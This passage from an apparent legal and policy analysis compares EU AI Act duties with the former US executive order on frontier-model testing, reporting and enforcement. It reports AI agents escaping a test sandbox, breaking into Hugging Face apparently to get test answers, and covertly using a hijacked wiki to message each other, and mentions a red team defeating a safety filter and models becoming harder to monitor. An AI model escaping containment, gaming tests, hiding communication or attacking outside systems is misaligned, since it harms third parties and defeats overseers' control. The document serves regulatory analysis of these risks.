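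The first exception covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must do no better than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This exception spares companies from repeating expensive tests on small or older designs. It will rarely apply to a company's most powerful new model, because that model is meant to outperform earlier ones.

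One weakness of the exception is that a model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but outsiders may never have tested that model.

The second exception applies if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The company can show that it looked by, for example, keeping a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty from the missing evaluation when it judges the risk.

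Unless the first exception applies, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot punish them for publishing their findings if they follow the Code's rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

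The company defines measurable levels of danger for each of the four risks, based mainly on what the model can do. For biological weapons, the first level might be a model that gives no more help than a textbook, the second a model that can help trained biologists, and the third a model that can help people with no training. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company has a warning point for the next model.

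The framework describes the protections needed at each level. The company must include a safety margin when it compares test results with these levels, because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. The Code does not specify the size of the margin or where the levels should be.

The company can go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add protections and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a bad result during training could require the company to stop.

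The company must also decide which attackers it will protect the model's weights against. These must include thieves without government backing, whom Samwald and colleagues describe as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also include insiders, a term that covers the model itself if it tries to copy its own weights. Whether the company must prepare for a foreign intelligence service depends on which other attackers it expects.

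#### The report to the AI Office

The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases the model. The report contains the results of all relevant tests and explains how the company ran them. For each test, it includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and the model's outputs, and officials can ask for more, so that they can judge the results for themselves.

The report must also justify the decision to release the model and describe what would make that justification fail. It includes any available reports from outside evaluators. If there were none, the company must explain which exception it used. The report must outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

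The AI Office does not have to approve the report, and a company can release its model the day it files the report. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it first provides a shorter one explaining why the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months. Other commitments cover staff responsibilities and deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

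The public sees less, because a company has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only when this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive business information.

### What signing the Code means

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but they must meet the Act's duties either way. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

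The Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law, because the Code's opening page states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that has not signed has the same duties and can use other methods to meet them. It must persuade the Commission that those methods are good enough.

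By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, including the American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral AI. Many of the others are small, and the European Commission expects the safety chapter to matter only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. In July 2025, xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far.

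Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued the same month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or 20-day tests, for example. But it does require state-of-the-art evaluation, and a company that does much less than the Code requires may struggle to argue that it has met that standard.

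The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either. The Code can still be used to assess companies that have not signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rules on outside testing with the practices of eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### One model under both regimes

To see how the two sets of rules would have worked together, suppose the order were still in force, BIS had adopted its draft reporting rule, and the EU duties applied as they do now. An American company that has signed the Code plans to train its first systemic-risk model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds. The company has also agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test its models.

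| Date | What the company does | What the US government receives | What the European Commission receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Calculates that a run starting in May will pass both thresholds | Nothing | Notification by 16 February |
| 16 March | Approves its safety framework | Nothing | The framework, within five business days |
| 15 April | Sends its quarterly notice | Notice of the run, then answers to BIS's questions | Nothing |
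| June | Runs quick automated tests during training | Nothing | Nothing |
| 15 July | Sends its quarterly notice | The run again, then answers to BIS's questions | Nothing |
| August | Runs full tests with outside evaluators and lends the model to the US institute | The institute's own findings | Nothing |
| September | Adds safeguards and repeats the tests | Any further findings by the institute | Nothing |
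| 1 October | Releases the model in the US and the EU | Nothing | The Model Report |
| 15 October | Sends its quarterly notice | Any changes, then answers to BIS's questions | Nothing |

In August, the testers find that a version of the model without safeguards can help people with no biology training complete a dangerous laboratory task. Under the company's framework, this result means the model needs strong protections. The company adds a filter to block such requests, but a red team gets past it in two days. The company improves the filter, tests it again in September, and decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

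By 1 October, the European Commission has a report with the August result, both red-team tests and the reasons for the release. BIS may get the full results later. If it sends questions on 1 August, after the July notice, the company's answers are due on 31 August, before the second round of tests. If BIS asks again on 1 November, the full results are due on 1 December, two months after the release. The institute would know about the danger earlier, but only because the company had agreed to the tests.

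The Commission would also learn much more than BIS about the company's reasoning, because the order required the company to report test results and safety measures but not to argue that the model was safe enough to release.

If the second filter had also failed, the company could still have released the model under the order, as long as it reported the results. The Code would have required it to make the risk acceptable first. A company that had not signed the Code would still have had a duty under the Act to reduce the risk, but no fixed procedure for deciding when it had reduced it enough.

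### The objection that developers test their own models

Both regimes depend heavily on tests that developers run on their own models. A company that has spent a lot of money training a model wants to release it, and its staff may choose easier tests or stop looking for problems once the results seem good. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation, argues that organisational bias and commercial priorities often constrain internal assessments. It adds that outsiders bring different methods and can find problems that staff have missed.

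This objection applies most strongly to the US order, which let developers choose which tests to run, if any. NIST's draft only recommended independent red teams. The government could have compared companies' reports, but without access to the models it could not have repeated the tests.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is a good reason for them to run tests, but it does not explain why only they should. NIST points out that the original developer best understands how a model was designed and trained, and can reduce risks early. Outsiders may need weeks to learn how to use a new model well.

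The Code's main solution is to require outside evaluators. The European think tank interface, which defended the requirement against growing opposition from industry, described it as perhaps the most disputed measure during the drafting. The final text keeps the requirement, with two exceptions. It also lets evaluators control the publication of their findings and gives the AI Office samples of the model's actual output. These rules make it harder for a company to hide a bad result.

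The evaluators are not fully independent in practice, because the company chooses them and decides how much access is "adequate". The Code gives examples of adequate access but does not define it. An evaluator who has a few weeks with a limited version of the model may miss problems that an attacker would find in a year.

Government testers could fill some of these gaps. UK AISI argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information when they assess models. According to NIST's draft, knowledge about weapons is often so closely guarded that companies lack the expertise to judge the risk. The US centre, which has no product to sell, can use such knowledge in its classified tests.

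But those tests are voluntary, and an administration that wants American companies to lead the world in AI might not welcome a report that one of their models is dangerous. Outsiders could check the centre's work when it published its findings. The reported ban on publishing and the informal link to the White House make its independence harder to judge. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to models whether or not the company consents.

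Even with better testers, the Code would still have a problem because each company defines its own levels of danger and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside evaluators can measure how much a model helps someone develop a biological weapon, but two companies could get identical results from the same evaluator and make opposite decisions about release. The AI Office sees the reasons for each decision and can challenge them, but usually after people have started using the model.

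## An incident in July 2026 and the duty to report it

The Act has required providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents since August 2025. In July 2026, models from the American developer OpenAI broke into another company's computers during a test. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in.

### What happened

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and told law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies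 say*.

OpenAI had been testing how good its models were at cyberattacks. The law firm HSF Kramer identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. It intended to confine them to a closed test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI said that it learned of this only after Hugging Face's announcement.

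The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials for some of its services. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the agents stole no customer data.

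On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported. The two companies made their disclosures within a fortnight of each other, both before 2 August, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models.

### What counts as a serious incident

The duty to report in Article 55(1)(c) covers only serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes in a client briefing that many of these terms are vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about this. For example, the Act does not specify how much harm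 to property counts as serious.

The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly match anything on the list. Nobody was hurt. A website for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure, and the company contained the attack, so it caused no irreversible disruption. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so access to Europeans' personal data might have met the condition on fundamental rights. Hugging Face had not finished checking for such access when it made its announcement. The cost of investigating and repairing the damage might count as harm to property if it was high enough. HSF Kramer concluded in late July that the answer depended on consequences that the two companies were still investigating.

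The Commission's non-binding guidelines strengthen the case for reporting, because they also treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. Their examples concern a model's own weights, which nobody stole here. But the models broke out of an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, then broke into another company's systems. It would be odd if the theft of a dangerous model counted as a serious breach but an attack by the model itself did not.

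Other EU laws require reports of cyber incidents, but they mostly place the duty on the victim. A company that loses control of personal data must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, whether the attacker was a person or a program. HSF Kramer points out that the AI Act instead places a duty on the model's provider. This matters when the victim does not know whose model attacked it, as happened with Hugging Face.

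### The Code's deadlines

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days. The time limit for the first report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
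| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete. While the incident continues, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

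If OpenAI realised on 17 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, its first report was due by 22 July if the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, or by 1 August if it was only serious harm to property.

A weakness of these deadlines is that they start when the provider notices an incident, so a provider with poor monitoring gets more time and may not report at all. OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German-language wiki in spring 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

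The Act also does not require companies to report near misses, where something goes wrong but causes no serious harm. The Code does mention them, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and must reassess its safety framework if they suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable, but it does not have to tell the AI Office about each one when it happens.

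OpenAI may have had such a warning. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, cites safety experts' findings that staff saw unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. If that is right, a duty to report near misses could have alerted the AI Office two months before the intrusion.

### The exemption for testing before release

Even if the intrusion was serious enough, the Act may not have applied to it. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing or development of a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption is meant to let developers experiment without first meeting the requirements for a finished product.

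In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the German think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules. OpenAI was testing the model internally and had not released it, whereas Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market. Küsters therefore sees "no clear reporting channel" to the AI Office.

Huxiu's commentary reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions of "general-purpose AI model", "provider" and "placing on the market". Together, these definitions seem to exclude a model that stays in its developer's laboratory, however powerful it is.

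According to Küsters, this gap is structural, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. These tests often involve the most capable models with the fewest safeguards, so a loss of control could be most dangerous during testing. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as commercial ones.

But Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed environment and affects real systems. OpenAI did not plan a real-world test, so the exception does not clearly fit, but attacking Hugging Face was not part of the planned test either. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as leaving a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental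 agent operates in the real world.

This is a reasonable reading of the exemption's purpose. Developers need freedom to experiment in a laboratory, but that does not justify exempting them when an experiment harms somebody outside the laboratory. The exemption's wording gives this reading less support, because it exempts the testing activity and does not mention what happens when a test goes wrong.

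### Routes to covering internal use

The exemption would matter less if a company's internal use of a model already counted as putting it into service or on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines this question. It defines internal deployment as making a model or system available for use only within the company that developed it. OpenAI's staff, for example, had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

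Pistillo finds four possible routes in Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act covers:

- **Putting a system into service.** The Act's definition includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU.
- **Placing a system on the market.** Making it available inside the company might count as supplying it.
- **Using a system in the EU.** The Act covers "deployers", meaning organisations that use AI systems, if they are based or located there.
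- **Using a system's output in the EU.** A system can be covered even if the company runs it elsewhere.

The memorandum then tests these arguments against the Act's exemptions. Besides Article 2(8), a company could invoke Article 2(6), which excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. That could cover a lot, since AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. Pistillo reads the exemption more narrowly. On his reading, the company must have developed and deployed the model specifically and only for scientific research, so a model that also reviews contracts for the legal department would not qualify.

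Pistillo concludes that the provisions are consistent if they apply to different stages. Research and testing before internal deployment are arguably outside the Act under Article 2(8). Once staff start using the model for their work, the Act applies, unless the model serves only scientific research. The memorandum still describes the Act's coverage of internal use as an open question.

This interpretation is of limited help in the Hugging Face case. The models were taking a test, and if the unreleased one was not yet in internal use, Pistillo's conclusion would probably leave it outside the Act. OpenAI has called it an internal research model, so the company might also invoke Article 2(6). Two of the four routes require use in the EU or a user located there, but OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States. All four routes concern AI systems, whereas Article 55 places its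 duties on providers of models, so a further step is needed to connect them.

The European Commission told MLex that internal use, including the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this does not give companies enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption, and says the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such incidents. Küsters suggests the Commission could clarify the rules through the Code or through guidance on Article 55.

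A simpler argument for a duty to report is that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, argues that OpenAI therefore had to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing *before* a model is placed on the market, so it cannot apply to a model already on sale. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model mainly caused the incident, or that the version under test had fewer safeguards than the one it sold. But the Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes, and removing a model's safeguards does not obviously make it a different model.

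OpenAI probably had to report the intrusion if it was serious enough, but only because a released model took part. The case for a duty would be much weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, 2026) similarly concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September. The exact date of its report is not public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned online article, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. If this is correct, and OpenAI learned of the intrusion only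 from Hugging Face's announcement, it must have told the Commission between 16 and 21 July, which would be within or very close to the Code's five-day limit.

Anthropic's position is less clear. The official's statement suggests that the company told the Commission about the three organisations, but an informal warning may not count as a report under Article 55. Both companies also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

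Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. A Commission spokesperson said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web took this to mean a report on the wiki. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, so the spokesperson may have been referring to the earlier report on Hugging Face.

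OpenAI filed no report on a third case. In September, independent researchers said that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The Act's wording gives it some room to do so, because neither the wiki nor the registry case had an obvious victim who suffered serious harm.

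### What the order would have required

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The US order would not have changed this even if still in force, because section 4.2(a) did not require anyone to report incidents involving AI models.

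The order did provide for recording AI errors in one field, health care. Section 8(b) gave the Department of Health and Human Services a year to set up a safety programme, with a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI and a plan for a central database of incidents that harmed patients. Such a database could have included harm from a hospital's faulty diagnostic tool, but not a break-in at another company by an AI model.

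The order's nearest provision for large models was the duty to report red-team results. OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit software flaws, one of the four subjects on the order's interim list. If the models were above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to report the test results. A careful company would have included in its report that the models had left the test environment. But the order only required companies to report a model's performance in tests, so a company could have argued that a test score was enough.

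Under its draft rule, BIS could also have asked about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. An agent that attacks a company without instructions easily fits that description. However, the agent's developer would have had to report the attack only if BIS asked a question that covered it. The government could also have demanded information directly under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, without the order, once it knew there was something to ask about.

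On the other hand, the order had no exemption for unreleased models. It applied to companies that were developing a dual-use foundation model or planned to, so the question that divides lawyers in Europe would not have arisen. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that reporting laws should focus more on models that the public cannot use, because developers are likely to use their most capable models internally first. The order already required reports on those models, but not on harm they caused. Arnold and Llerena also doubt that US state laws on AI incidents required a report in this case.

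### What each government would have learned, and when

The table compares the two regimes under five assumptions: that BIS had adopted its draft rule, that both models were above the US threshold, that OpenAI recognised its models on 17 July, that the EU duty applied, and that the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. The date of BIS's questions is invented.

| Date in 2026 | European Commission | US government under the order |
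|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Nothing | Quarterly notice, with no mention of the intrusion |
| 22 July | First incident report due | Nothing |
| 1 August | Nothing | BIS sends its questions |
| 19 August | First update due, if the incident is still open | Nothing |
| 31 August | Nothing | Answers due, including test results |

In this example, BIS would have received its information about six weeks after the European Commission, and long after OpenAI had told the public. BIS might have learned sooner if it had already been reviewing OpenAI's answers to earlier questions, since companies would have had only seven days to clarify an answer. But it would have had to read the news and find an earlier answer that needed clarifying. If BIS had asked nothing after the July notice, the next notice would not have been due until 15 October.

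The reports would also have differed in content. The Code requires a provider to describe the harm, the chain of events that led to it and its response, and later to analyse the causes. Arnold and Llerena say similar questions remained unanswered in July, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. BIS would have learned more about the test and about OpenAI's other models and training plans, which could have helped it judge how likely a similar event was.

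If the unreleased model had acted alone, the EU AI Act might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The Commission would then have relied on OpenAI to report it voluntarily. The US government would still have had a right to the test results, though they would have arrived late and perhaps incomplete.

By 16 July, American law enforcement knew about the intrusion from Hugging Face's report but did not know that OpenAI's models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with authorities outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. With such an agreement, the Commission could give the US government the details of an incident between two American companies.

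## Who enforces: the Commerce Department and the AI Office

The European Commission could not compel OpenAI to answer questions about the Hugging Face intrusion until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began to apply. Under the US order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could compel answers from the start. BIS could only demand information, whereas the Commission can also test a model, require changes to it, take it off the market and fine its provider. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information but had taken no further action.

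### What BIS could do if a developer refused

Besides sending surveys, BIS could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and take sworn testimony under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. If a company ignored a subpoena, the government could ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt.

The section, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, punishes wilful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A general sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, can raise the fine to $200,000 for a company. Either sum is tiny compared with the cost of training a large model. Prison was probably the better deterrent, because an executive who decided to withhold a report would face it personally.

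BIS could not impose these penalties itself. Prosecutors would have had to prove in court that the refusal was wilful, so a company that missed a deadline by mistake would have committed no crime. Lying to the government was riskier, because a separate federal law punishes false statements with up to five years in prison.

None of this let BIS halt or recall a model, whatever its developer reported. The order provided only for reports, and the draft rule of September 2024 included no right to run tests, though BIS might have argued that its power to inspect property covered a model on a company's servers.

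It is hard to know how well companies complied with the survey of January 2024, but no prosecution over it is publicly known.

### Why the public did not see the reports

The statute's confidentiality rule covers any report that a company asks the government to keep secret or that the president considers confidential. An official who wilfully discloses such a report faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, the same penalty the section sets for refusing to report.

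Developers had good reason to ask for secrecy, since their reports described security measures and unreleased models. But secrecy also prevented outsiders from comparing what a company told the government with what it told its customers. A developer could have reported a worrying test result to BIS while advertising the model as safe.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code, so most of what providers send to the AI Office also stays out of public view. The Commission can act on a confidential report by requiring the provider to make changes, whereas BIS could only inform other parts of the government, which may not have had powers of their own.

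### The Commission's powers in order

Article 88 gives the Commission the sole power to enforce the Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the enforcement. A national authority with concerns about a model can ask the Commission to use its powers, but cannot fine the provider under these rules.

#### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and for any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before the Commission sends the request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which may settle simple questions without a formal demand.

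On paper, the US power to investigate was broader in some ways. Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act do not let the Commission search a provider's offices or question its staff under oath.

#### Access to the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board of member state representatives. It can do so when a provider's answers are not enough to judge whether it has complied, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

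The US AI Safety Institute, by contrast, needed developers' agreement to access their models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models even before their release, though this is not certain. Article 92 does not limit evaluations to released models, but a provider could object that Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before release from the whole Act.

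#### Changes, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54. It can also require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Commission does not have to find a breach first, so it could require stronger safeguards from a provider that had followed the Code of Practice in full.

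The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers copies that customers already have. The two differ little in practice for a model that runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can switch off access. A recall would achieve much less for an open model, because nobody can retrieve all the downloaded copies.

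These measures are "requests" in the article's wording, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The AI Office can again start with a structured dialogue. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance, which include a hearing before most decisions.

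#### Fines

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that has, intentionally or negligently, done any of the following:

- broken the Act's relevant rules
- failed to answer a request for information, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- refused access to a model for an evaluation
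- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission required

Suppose a company had a turnover of €20 billion last year. Its maximum EU fine would be 3 per cent of that, or €600 million, because this is more than €15 million. That equals about 11 days of sales, compared with roughly five minutes for the US maximum of $200,000.

The two limits are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, but the Commission could still fine it up to €15 million.

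The company with €20 billion in sales could be fined the full €600 million for negligently leaving an incident out of its answers, even if its model met every requirement. The actual amount would probably be lower. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider has made under the Code. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

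The table sets these powers beside those BIS had while the order was in force.

| Power | BIS | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect premises, take sworn testimony | Yes | No |
| Test the model | Only with the developer's consent | Yes |
| Require safeguards | No | Yes |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for withholding information | $10,000, or up to $200,000 for a company under the sentencing statute | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
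| Prison | Up to a year, after conviction | No |

### How the AI Office learns about problems

The Act's scientific panel helps the AI Office decide what to investigate. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and no country can have more than three nationals on the panel. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who also helped write the Code's safety chapter.

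Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the upper tier. An alert could therefore flag a capable model below the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. If it needs more information, it can ask the Commission to request it from the provider.

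The Act expressly lists an alert among the grounds for evaluating a model, so the Commission would find it awkward to ignore a well-argued one, though it is not obliged to act.

Article 89 gives downstream providers, the companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products, a right to complain. For example, a firm that makes software for sorting job applications could complain if the model's developer refused to explain the model's limitations. The firm would have to name the rule it believed the developer had broken and give its reasons.

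Employees may know about a problem long before customers or outside experts do. Article 87 extends the EU whistleblower directive's protections against dismissal and other retaliation to people who report breaches of the Act. However, the directive works through the national laws of member states, so it may offer little help to an engineer at an American developer in San Francisco.

The AI Office has set up online tools for complaints and whistleblowers and a separate reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The reporting scheme in section 4.2(a) of the order had no comparable channels, and BIS relied on reports from developers and from the owners of large computing clusters.

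### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the office's approach very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected providers to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed an EU representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55.

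The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, and Stan reports that refusing a request is itself punishable under the Act. A provider that declined to answer because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

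Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. It asked AI developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

### Virkkunen's speeches in October

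The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as models that escape human control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security topic included whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. Virkkunen named external evaluation and monitoring again in a speech in Dublin on 14 October.

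All three are reasonable questions to ask after the summer's intrusions. The Code also covers their subjects in much more detail than Article 55 does, for example in its rules on outside evaluators, so the answers should help the AI Office compare companies that signed the Code with those that did not.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in Dublin either, but the news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had already reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether the two companies first received questions in August or in a later round. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's three incidents, and noted that the Act might not cover models that escape during testing.

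The Commission did not seem to share that doubt. On 9 October Virkkunen also said that the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In Dublin she said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies comply, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). However, only the Court of Justice can settle what Article 2(8) exempts, and it would need a case to do so.

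### More questions, and possible formal cases

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

The question about effects in the EU may matter legally because the Act's systemic risks are risks at Union level, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies. Evidence that an agent had reached European systems or data would make it harder to argue that the incidents were unrelated to the EU.

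The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often check what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. If that reasoning becomes unreadable or misleading, a company may notice an escape later, or not at all, which would delay or prevent its report under the Code.

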